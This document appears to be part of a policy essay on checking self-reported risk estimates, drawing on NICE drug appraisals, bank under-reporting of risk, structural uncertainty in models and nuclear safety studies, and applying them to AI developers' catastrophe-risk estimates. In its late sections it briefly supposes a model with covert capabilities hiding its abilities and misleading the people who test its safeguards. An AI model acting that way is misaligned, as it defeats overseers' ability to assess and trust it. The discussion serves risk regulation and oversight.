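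In each of NICE's single technology appraisals, the company submits a report and a working model to an academic or other independent team called an Evidence Review Group. In *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis*, a review group describes one such appraisal, of a drug for an eye disease. The group received the company's confidential model, changed several key assumptions and recalculated the drug's cost-effectiveness.

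*The use of exploratory analyses* (Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) studied 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. The groups had eight weeks for each assessment and recalculated the cost per QALY in 93 of the appraisals, with a median of seven new analyses.

| What the review group did | Share of the 93 reports |
|---|---|
| Tested other reasonable assumptions or data | 89% |
| Produced its own preferred estimate | 48% |
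| Corrected a clear error | 35% |
| Corrected a departure from NICE's rules, the agreed scope or good practice | 18% |

The categories overlap. Clear errors were common, but the groups more often disagreed with a judgement that the company could have defended.

The appraisal of pemetrexed, a cancer drug, shows how much more such judgements can matter. The company estimated a cost of £33,732 per QALY. The review group found that a mistake in calculating later treatment had made the drug look slightly better, and correcting it raised the figure to £33,817. Correcting another mistake, in the timing of costs and benefits, raised the company's figure to £34,860. The company had also discounted some future costs and benefits twice, which made the drug look worse, and correcting that lowered its figure to £32,091. The mistakes went in both directions, and none changed the result by more than 5%.

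When the group made all its changes together, the cost rose by 40% to £47,239. The most influential changes were removing the company's limit on treatment cycles per patient and using different quality-of-life values. The limit had lowered the drug's cost in the model, so a PSA that kept it would have produced a distribution centred on the wrong value.

For dabigatran, which prevents strokes, the company's estimate was £7,940 per QALY and the group's was £24,173. The committee concluded that the most plausible figure was below £20,000. In another appraisal, the company compared aripiprazole, a treatment for schizophrenia, mainly with olanzapine, although NICE understood that doctors usually started with risperidone. The company's reason was that the evidence on other comparisons was poor. But a developer who reports marginal risk similarly chooses a baseline, and can make its model look safer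 by comparing it with a more dangerous one.

The committees often sided with the reviewers, at least at first. Kaltenthaler and colleagues list 81 appraisals in which the committee issued a draft decision. In 33 of these, the company had put the cost at £20,000 per QALY or less. The committee agreed that the cost was this low in nine, preferred a higher figure in four and couldn't settle on a figure in 20. The sample makes companies look less reliable than they were, because it omits 19 appraisals that went straight to a positive final decision, and in 15 of those the company's estimate was also £20,000 or less.

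At least one of the group's analyses clearly influenced the recommendation in 72% of the drafts and 47% of the final decisions. The share fell partly because companies responded to the drafts, sometimes with better evidence and sometimes with a discount or similar arrangement known as a Patient Access Scheme. The reviewers' numbers gave companies a reason to improve their offers, and in 23 appraisals the company proposed a scheme after the draft. In 15 of those, NICE then changed a negative recommendation to a positive one.

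In these comparisons, reviewers often judged company estimates to be too optimistic. The comparisons can't prove the reviewers right, because nobody later observed the true cost per QALY. Banks offer a better test, because their estimates can be checked against their actual losses.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called equity capital, so that they can absorb losses. The international Basel standards let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank that reports less risk can therefore hold less capital.

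#### Trading losses

A bank reports the "value at risk" from its trading, usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators scale this up to a ten-day period and multiply it by at least three to set the capital requirement. If the bank takes more risk, its reported value should rise, but losses should still exceed it on only one day in 100. The number of days when losses exceed the reported value is therefore a test of the report's accuracy, however risky the bank is.

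*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. If the reports were accurate, a bank would have about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but it rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

Most of that rise could simply be a market shock that no model foresaw. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and allowed for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. They estimate that such a bank under-reported its risk by about 20%. Poor modelling alone would not explain why the errors followed a shortage of capital,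 which is when a bank gains most from reporting low risk.

Begley and colleagues used the penalty system to try to rule out another possibility, that the banks worst prepared for the crisis lost capital and had failing models at the same time. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in the "green" zone. With five to nine it is in the "yellow" zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, and with ten or more it is in the "red" zone. A bank already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from further breaches. Such banks had 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, against 0.28 for those heading for the green zone.

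This second test is weaker than the first. Only 24 observations were in the yellow group, and a bank with many recent breaches may just have a worse model. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality should not change suddenly at the boundary, and they found a similar gap among banks close to it.

A bank can game its reported risk by choosing permitted methods that lower it, without entering a false number. After a market crash, averaging over three years of data may give a lower estimate than using only the last year. Assumptions about how different investments move together can also change the result. Begley and colleagues found that reported risk followed past market volatility less closely when banks had less capital. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova directly examined banks' choices of simulation method, holding period and length of data history, and found that banks with little equity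 chose less conservative methods. A reviewer who checked each method separately might find nothing wrong.

The penalties were too small and too slow to prevent under-reporting. The multiplier could rise only from 3 to 4. A bank that under-reported by 20% would need less capital than an honest bank until its multiplier exceeded 3.75, because 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. It would also face stricter supervision, but by then it might find it easier to raise capital. The reports were least reliable when regulators most needed them. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, banks with one standard deviation less equity had 4.35 more breaches.

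#### Loans to German companies

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses an unusually good comparison of German banks' default estimates. From 2007, large German banks could set their capital requirements using their own estimates of the probability that a borrower would default. Supervisors had to approve the models first, and banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default within a year, although only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement.

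Banks' estimates of the same company's default probability in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where the estimates affected capital requirements. At a typical default probability, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. As in the study of trading risk, the bias was larger at banks with less capital.

Behn and colleagues then compared the estimates with actual defaults. If banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The error was largest for the loans that banks had rated safest. The capital requirement for these loans was 1.9% of the amount lent, but actual default rates implied 6.1%. Under the regulators' formula, a small reduction in an already low default probability greatly reduced the required capital, so banks had the most to gain from optimism about these loans.

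The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them, but Behn and colleagues don't allege outright fraud. The bias appeared mainly in new loans. Banks underestimated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before. They did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, a change that supervisors might have noticed.

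One possible reason is that staff ignored unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as a poor impression of a borrower's managers. Another is competition between banks, which could have this effect without anyone intending it. If several banks want to lend to the same borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the business. Its new loans will then default more often than its model predicts, even if the model was accurate on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, although they think the interest rates are evidence against it as a full explanation.

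AI developers could produce the same effect. If each makes an honest but imprecise estimate of its model's risk and releases the model only when the estimate is below a limit, the released models will include a disproportionate number whose risk the developer underestimated. The estimates a regulator sees for released models would therefore be biased, even if every developer had been honest.

### What the checks needed

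Approving the models in advance did not prevent the bias in Germany. Supervisors examined hundreds of models, usually one at a time, and could not see the interest rates that Behn and colleagues used. Behn and colleagues also doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would change their behaviour to suit those models too.

Regulators responded with limits that depend less on trusting the bank. The Basel rules agreed in 2017 set stricter minimum values for default probabilities and narrowed the choice of methods for estimating them. They also added an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the standard method's. In the same year, the European Central Bank began more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models, with about 100 staff. Major jurisdictions still had to implement the new Basel rules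 when Behn and colleagues wrote, so their study can't show whether the floors worked.

To set a floor, regulators need a standard method that gives a reasonable answer without the company's help, though they don't need to observe future losses or have access to the bank's model. Bank regulators had such a method from earlier rules, but none exists for estimating the probability that an AI model contributes to a catastrophe. A floor would also reduce the benefit of careful analysis, because a developer with good evidence that its risk is below the floor would still be assigned the floor.

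NICE's review groups have the best record of changing decisions before any harm occurs. They need a model they can run, enough expertise to question its assumptions, and time. METR's reviewers assessed Anthropic's August decomposition from the report alone, so they had no model to run. But access doesn't help if the model is too poor to repair. In one appraisal, a review group refused to combine its minor corrections into a new figure because that would have given the company's estimates "misleading credibility".

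The German study suggests another check, which is to get estimates of the same quantity from people who don't benefit from a low answer. For AI, outside experts could estimate the inputs without seeing the developer's figures. If the developer's figures were consistently lower, a regulator would have a reason to investigate, though the developer might know something the outsiders didn't. But few people understand both advanced AI and a field such as biological weapons, and many of those who do may work for developers or hope to.

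Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most objective check. It is almost useless for catastrophes, but it can detect a bank that under-reports its value at risk. If the bank's daily results follow a bell curve and it under-reports by 20%, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 3% of days instead of 1%. It then has roughly a 90% chance of at least five breaches in a year of 250 trading days, enough to put it in the yellow zone. A bank that reports accurately has about an 11% chance of the same result.

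Suppose an AI developer reports an annual risk of catastrophe of 1 in a million when the true risk is 1 in 10,000. It has understated the risk a hundredfold, but there is still a 99.9% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. The regulator would almost certainly see the same record as if the reported figure had been correct.

Data on outcomes would still be missing even if a law gave reviewers access to a developer's risk model and a government paid for an independent team. Regulators could still check some inputs against experience, such as how often users get past a safeguard or phishing emails succeed. A developer who wanted a low total risk estimate would then have the most freedom in setting the inputs that nobody can check and in choosing which routes to catastrophe to include.

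## Why is structural uncertainty left out, and can it be included?

A rule that requires distributions for a risk model's inputs doesn't cover the model's form, which includes the choice of which routes to catastrophe to model. An analyst can give a distribution only to something already in the model. If a route is missing, it is missing from every simulation draw, and better data on the other inputs will only narrow the range around the wrong value.

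In March 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers' model neglected one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to contribute most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed similarly. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat underground. The true age, about 4.5 billion years, is more than a hundred times his upper limit. These examples show how far off a range can be, but because they were chosen as famous failures, they don't show how often ranges fail.

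Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, write the gap as an equation:

- Z = f(X) + δ

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) describes the uncertainty about a model's inputs, but in effect it assumes that the model would give the true value if every input were exactly right. Strong and colleagues warn that readers may mistake the result for the total uncertainty.

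### Extending a survival curve

Cancer drug appraisals depend heavily on the curve that extends a trial's survival data over patients' lifetimes, because many patients may still be alive when NICE considers the drug. *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* (Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard, 2020) cites a review of NICE's cancer appraisals from 2017. The economic models in those appraisals covered 31 years on average, 15 times the median follow-up. In one leukaemia trial, only 15 of 194 patients on the new treatment had died after 38 months, and the company's model covered 20 years.

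Gallacher and colleagues tested the curves on simulated trials, where they knew the right answer. One set imitated a trial of pembrolizumab for advanced urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract. The simulated patients went 5.6 months on average before their cancer progressed or they died, and the monthly risk of this stayed constant. Gallacher and colleagues generated 10,000 such trials and fitted eight kinds of curve to each. Five of them gave these results:

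| Curve | Average estimate (months) | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.3 |
| Weibull | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.3 |
| Gompertz | 6.1 | 5.0 to 8.9 |
| Log-normal | 9.1 | 7.2 to 11.6 |
| Log-logistic | 10.2 | 8.3 to 12.5 |

With a log-logistic curve, the risk eventually falls, so the curve implies many good years for a few patients after the trial ends. An analyst who chose it would overestimate the average by 82%. A PSA that varied only this curve's parameters would probably give a range about as wide as the one in the table, with the true value well outside it.

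Analysts usually compare how well the curves fit the data. All 28 of the 2017 cancer appraisals used at least one of the standard scores AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. In this simulation, the curve with the best AIC came within 10% of the truth in 77% of trials, and the curve with the best BIC in 84%. When the true data came from a Weibull curve, in which the risk can change over time, these shares fell to 60% and 66%. In one trial in 20, the curve with the best AIC gave an average of more than 22 months, when the true average was 5.8. This was a fairly favourable case, because about four-fifths of the patients in the original trial had already died or got worse.

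Gallacher and colleagues looked only at how well the curves fit the data. In real appraisals, analysts also ask whether the long-term predictions are plausible, and clinicians would probably reject some of the worst curves. But clinicians may disagree about a new kind of drug, and their judgement affects the choice of curve without appearing in the PSA.

### A worked appraisal

The effect on a decision is easier to see in an assessment of surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Surgeons can open the abdomen or repair the artery from inside, a procedure called EVAR. A trial had followed patients for three years on average, and a model extended the results over the remaining lives of 74-year-old men. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, examined three effects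 in this model that were plausible but uncertain:

- Aneurysm patients die of cardiovascular disease more often than other men.
- EVAR increases cardiovascular deaths in the second year after surgery.
- EVAR increases later deaths from the aneurysm itself.

The evidence for the effect on aneurysm deaths came from seven deaths, six after EVAR and one after open surgery. Jackson and colleagues ran a PSA with all three effects in the model, then reran it with some or all of them removed.

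| Effects removed | Extra cost of EVAR | Extra QALYs | Chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | £3,790 | −0.023 | 1% |
| Higher cardiovascular risk of patients | £4,130 | 0.012 | 2% |
| EVAR's effect on cardiovascular deaths | £3,710 | 0.083 | 8% |
| EVAR's effect on aneurysm deaths | £3,870 | 0.075 | 7% |
| Both effects of EVAR | £3,790 | 0.18 | 43% |
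| All three | £4,150 | 0.21 | 52% |

In the base case, EVAR costs more and leaves patients slightly worse off. With all three effects removed, it costs £19,800 per QALY, just below the lower end of NICE's range at the time. The average health gain in the last row, 0.21 QALYs, is outside the base-case PSA's 95% interval of −0.19 to 0.15. Removing one effect at a time never raises the chance that EVAR is cost-effective above 8%. Structural assumptions, like inputs, can matter much more in combination than separately.

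Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could treat structural uncertainty as parameter uncertainty by keeping every effect in the model and giving each a wide distribution, but they object that large models with little data predict poorly. The boundary between the two is therefore partly the analyst's choice, and a regulator who required distributions only for "parameters" would let the developer decide what counts as a parameter.

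### How often analysts examine the model's form

Analysts examine structure less often than inputs. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines* (Ortiz-de-Lejarazu Leonardo, Díez Domingo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven Spanish studies of flu vaccines. All seven contained a PSA, and four also contained some kind of scenario analysis. These scenarios changed the vaccine's effectiveness or the definition of a complication, or calculated how effective a vaccine would have to be to justify its price. None of the scenarios the review describes used a different model.

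Structural uncertainty is left out partly because of official guidance. Bae and colleagues describe many countries' recommendations on it as largely vague, and *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* notes that guidelines from national funding bodies such as Australia's give it relatively little attention. Energy modellers don't answer to drug assessors, but according to *The state of macro-energy systems research*, they too have historically concentrated on parameters and often don't use their simulation methods for structure. Modellers can base distributions for inputs on the confidence intervals that trials report, but trials don't report one for the form of a model. Building a second model also takes much more work than widening a distribution.

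#### When two teams model the same choice

The Spanish review also contains two studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same two vaccines for people over 65. A study sponsored by Sanofi found that a high-dose vaccine would prevent 36,476 more cases than an adjuvanted one (which contains an ingredient to strengthen the immune response) and cost €24,353 per QALY gained. A year later, a study sponsored by Seqirus found that the adjuvanted vaccine would prevent 5,405 more cases than the high-dose one and save €63.6 million.

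Both teams used a decision tree and ran a PSA, but they chose different evidence on how well the vaccines work. Seqirus's team combined seven observational studies with very inconsistent results, while Sanofi's relied partly on a large randomised trial. Prices can't explain the disagreement, because the Sanofi study assumed a larger price gap (€24 a dose, compared with €12) and still favoured the more expensive vaccine. A PSA that varies the inputs around one team's choice of evidence can easily miss the other team's answer.

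These were rival companies, so the gap could reflect bias as well as honest disagreement. Some of the reviewers worked for Sanofi. NICE's independent review groups also often differed from the companies, for example by a factor of three on dabigatran. A regulator could learn something about structural uncertainty by asking two teams to model the same risk without seeing each other's work.

#### A team that refused to run the simulation

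Some analysts think a PSA can be worse than no PSA at all. Peters, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes*, compared ways of finding people with diabetes caused by a mutation in a single gene, who often receive the wrong treatment. They had planned a PSA but dropped it because it could not fully capture important structural uncertainties and "would therefore be misleading". Their treatment data came from only 45 patients. They modelled many of these patients' long-term complications using a type 1 diabetes model that nobody had validated for monogenic diabetes.

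Their worry was reasonable, but they replaced the PSA mainly with an analysis that changed one input at a time. Almost every variation left targeted testing cheaper than no testing. That analysis still relied on the borrowed disease model, and it could not show what happens when several inputs are wrong together. They would have told readers more by publishing the PSA, stating that it assumed the borrowed model was right, and adding scenarios with different patterns of complications. If AI developers could refuse to propagate uncertainty on the same grounds, they would always have an excuse, because no model of catastrophic risk captures all the structural uncertainties.

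### Four ways to include it

#### Separate scenarios

The simplest method is scenario analysis, with a separate result Y for each set of assumptions, as in the aneurysm table:

- Yₖ = fₖ(X), for each model k

This requires no data on which model is right. But decision-makers have to judge for themselves how credible each scenario is, as *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) points out. A committee that sees chances of 1%, 8% and 52% may not know what to do with them. The analyst also chooses which scenarios to show. An analyst who had removed only one effect at a time from the aneurysm model could have reported that the conclusion was robust.

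#### Weighted averages

An analyst can instead give each model a weight and combine the results:

- P(result) = Σ wₖ × P(result | model k)

If there are data to compare the models with, the weights can come from the same scores that cancer analysts use to choose a curve. L is the likelihood (how probable the observed data are under the fitted model), p is the number of parameters and n is the sample size:

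- AIC = −2 ln L + 2p
- BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n
- wₖ is proportional to exp(−AICₖ/2) or exp(−BICₖ/2)

Jackson and colleagues averaged models with all eight combinations of their three effects. EVAR had a 7% chance of being cost-effective with AIC weights and a 35% chance with BIC weights. The results differ because BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily in large samples. The model with none of the three effects had a weight of about 56% under BIC and less than 3% under AIC. Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC because it aims at good predictions, whereas BIC suits cases in which one of the candidate models is true, and they doubt that any simple model of mortality is true. They also assumed that the three choices were independent. When they linked the two effects of EVAR completely, the chance under AIC rose from 7% to 11%.

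The weights can reflect only what the data can test. A curve may fit three years of follow-up well and still be wrong about year 15. Strong and colleagues add that health economists almost never observe the quantity they are predicting, the total costs and benefits over many years. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to score competing models against, so their weights would have to come from judgement. Jackson and colleagues allow such weights, but an average based on judgement can look as objective as one based on data, so a developer should publish each model's result beside it.

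#### Turning the choice into a parameter

A structural choice can also become an uncertain quantity inside a larger model:

- Y = f(X, S), where S has its own distribution

In the ransomware example, S could be 1 if attackers can reach an unpatched server and 0 if they can't. The chance of a successful attack was 18% with the server and 10% without it. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that attackers can reach such a server, the overall chance is 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 10% = 12.4%. A weighted average of two models would give the same figure, but the question is now whether attackers can reach an unpatched server, which an expert can judge and an inspector can check.

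*A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011) recommends expanding the model in this way until its parameters cover all the possible structural choices. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues) applies the approach to choices about which treatments to compare, which events to include, which statistical method to use and how a disease behaves. It concludes that only this method can inform a decision about whether to research a structural uncertainty further. Where data are missing, experts can provide the distribution of S, as *Using expert elicitation to resolve issues of structural uncertainty* (Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel, 2006) proposed.

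A larger model needs more information, and there may not be enough. For example, the generalised gamma curve includes the exponential and Weibull curves as special cases, so an analyst who fits it doesn't have to choose between them. The generalised F curve is more flexible still and includes the generalised gamma. But in some of Gallacher and colleagues' simulations of a breast cancer trial, where few patients had relapsed, only 17% of attempts to fit the generalised F succeeded. The method also covers only alternatives that someone has thought of, which nuclear analysts call the problem of completeness.

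#### An explicit term for model error

Strong and colleagues give δ its own distribution. They tried this on a simplified version of a model that NICE had used to assess exercise on prescription. Because few people could say how wrong a whole model might be, they went through it one calculation at a time. At each step they asked whether the right inputs would produce the right output, and if not, they added an error term. This produced 48 terms, most with a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity concerned.

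| Analysis | Average net benefit per person | 95% range | Chance of being cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With error terms added | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| After rebuilding the weakest part | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

Knowing all the structural errors would have reduced the variance of the result twice as much as knowing all the inputs. Most of this reduction came from the part of the model that calculated how many people would develop each disease. The original model assumed that a constant share of people kept exercising. Strong and colleagues rebuilt this part so that some people stopped exercising each year, and the average benefit fell by about 70%.

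The error terms widened the range, but they couldn't show that the original estimate was too high, because Strong and colleagues had given them an average of zero. They were mainly useful for showing which part of the model to examine. Strong and colleagues also chose the 5% by judgement. When they tried values from 2.5% to 10%, the same part of the model remained the most important, but they recognise that a full statement of uncertainty would need a better basis for the figure. In an attack model, the "leak" term that Murray and colleagues set to zero could serve a similar purpose to the error terms.

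An error term that averages zero makes little sense for a very small probability, because the true value can be far above the estimate but only slightly below it. Doubt about the model therefore raises the expected risk.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues build on this asymmetry. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. They argue that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

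- P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported 1 in a billion. The same correction hardly changes larger risks. A reported risk of 10% would become about 9.99%.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into bad theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. δ is narrower, because Strong and colleagues exclude slips and coding errors from it. Such mistakes are common enough to matter at these probabilities. One study that Ord and colleagues cite found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though mostly from rounding and transcription. Another estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all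 journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Neither figure measures how often safety arguments fail, but a developer who claims that its argument has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw should explain why it is so much more reliable than published research.

A closer example is the risk assessment for RHIC, a particle collider in New York. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth, and put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected analysis put the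 risk even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) matters as much as P(not A).

When a reported probability is small enough, its exact value no longer matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

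#### The three-factor example again

In the earlier example of an AI catastrophe with three independent factors, the mean risk was 1.9 in 100,000 and the threshold was 1 in 100,000. Suppose all three estimates assume that the model has no strong covert capabilities. There is a 1% chance that this shared premise is false, and if it is, each factor has a probability of 0.3. The risk is then 0.3³ = 2.7%, and the new mean is

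- 0.99 × 0.000019 + 0.01 × 0.027 ≈ 0.00029, or 2.9 in 10,000

| | Premise certain | 1% chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.9 in 100,000 | 29 in 100,000 |
| 95th percentile | 5.4 in 100,000 | 6.9 in 100,000 |
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | 17% | 18% |

The mean is 15 times higher, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that the premise fails. The 95th percentile and the chance of exceeding a threshold barely change, so a rule based only on those figures would miss most of the expected harm from a failed premise.

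### Are the added numbers just guesses?

Nobody measured the 1% or the 0.3. If each factor were 0.1 instead of 0.3 when the premise fails, the added risk would be 27 times smaller. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available, and they consider P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails, the harder of the two to estimate. Past errors give at least a rough guide to how often arguments fail, but there is no similar record of how often a catastrophe follows.

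One reply is that leaving out the chance of a flaw is also a guess, because a developer who reports only P(X | A) as the total risk has in effect set that chance to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and can't avoid this when they must make a decision and doing nothing is one of the options. I find this a convincing reason to consider the possibility of a flaw, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable.

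Thorstad (2025) raises a stronger objection in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. Thorstad criticises longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, for assigning a probability such as 1% to an extreme claim and then relying on the size of the stakes to make the claim matter. Anyone can invent more such claims, including ones that support the opposite conclusion. Thorstad therefore wants substantial arguments instead of "manufactured probabilities" and thinks the default probability for an implausible claim should be tiny.

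This would be a good reason to reject a regulator's demand that a developer add 1% for every disaster someone can imagine. It is a weaker objection to assigning a probability to a premise that the developer's own argument depends on, especially when the developer names that premise as a limitation, as Anthropic does with covert capabilities. A rule could require probabilities only for premises of this kind, with a reason for each.

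A regulator can also avoid choosing a figure by working backwards from the limit, as Ord and colleagues do for the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people, P(X | not A) × P(not A) has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. In the three-factor example, the risk from the failed premise would reach the threshold on its own unless the premise's probability of failing were below about 1 in 2,700. The developer would therefore have to be more than 99.96% sure that its model had no strong covert capabilities. A board can discuss whether the evidence justifies that much confidence without agreeing on a best estimate.

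The calculation also shows that more precise estimates of the three factors would barely reduce the added risk, but a second argument for safety could reduce it a great deal. The LHC's physicists had more than one argument. They argued that any black holes would decay. They also argued that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which made them easier to rule out from the effects of cosmic rays, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose an AI developer had a second argument showing that the risk would be low even if the premise about covert capabilities failed, and this argument also had a 1% chance of being wrong. If the two failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000, and the added risk would fall from 27 in 100,000 to 0.27 in 100,000.

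Making the two arguments independent is difficult, because a model that can hide its abilities may also be able to mislead the people who test its safeguards. Both arguments could then fail for the same reason. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team look for a danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment. A developer's red team may be most useful if it looks for a single false assumption that would defeat both arguments.

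## What do nuclear safety, waste disposal and US rule-making show?

Advocates of quantitative AI risk assessment often cite nuclear power, where engineers began with poor risk estimates and improved them over decades. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, now uses those estimates when it decides whether a plant may change its equipment or procedures, but it never relies on them alone. US agencies have also required formal uncertainty analysis for a nuclear waste repository and for the most expensive federal rules.

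### The first reactor risk study

Engineers spent about twenty years trying to calculate the chance of a major reactor accident before they produced a usable estimate. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, recounts that General Electric began in 1953 with the plutonium reactors at Hanford, planning to combine the probabilities of many small malfunctions. But its staff had unsuitable failure data and couldn't imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and in 1964 they admitted that they had no working model. A year later, a contractor gave the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would have one major accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Commission had wanted the estimates for a report, which it didn't publish.

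In 1972 the Commission tried again with a team of more than 50 people under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT. Their Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared in 1975. It was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of events into an estimate of risk. Analysts begin with an event such as a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. For each system, they work backwards to the combinations of faulty parts and human errors that could disable it.

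The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The uncertainty was a factor of 5 either way, giving a range of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The NRC called the study "realistic" and announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

### What the reviewers found

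Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low, because some of the study's assumptions were cautious, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and others were optimistic.

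The study was meant to carry uncertainty through the whole calculation, but it left gaps. Lewis and colleagues list three: the failure of control rods in one type of reactor, some ways in which the containment building could fail, and the effects of radiation on health. The study also applied results from only two reactors to about 100 without adding any uncertainty for the differences. Many of the others lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in a reactor it examined.

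The control rods show how an arbitrary assumption can hide uncertainty. Operators stop a reactor by inserting the rods, and the authors needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the answer would be 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affected all three rods, it would be 10⁻⁶. The authors took the geometric mean of these two extremes:

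- √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the study's procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an NRC analysis based on one failure in 659 reactor-years of operation, when inspectors found the whole shutdown system of a German reactor out of action. That implied a failure rate four to five times the study's figure. Where the data were too sparse for a single number, Lewis and colleagues would have published upper and lower bounds and carried both through the rest of the calculation.

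Even the study's defenders conceded that its error bounds may have been too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study with operating experience, cites an industry report that described the bounds as "perhaps understated", though not necessarily greatly. So the study may well have overestimated the risk and understated the uncertainty in its estimate.

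### What the NRC kept

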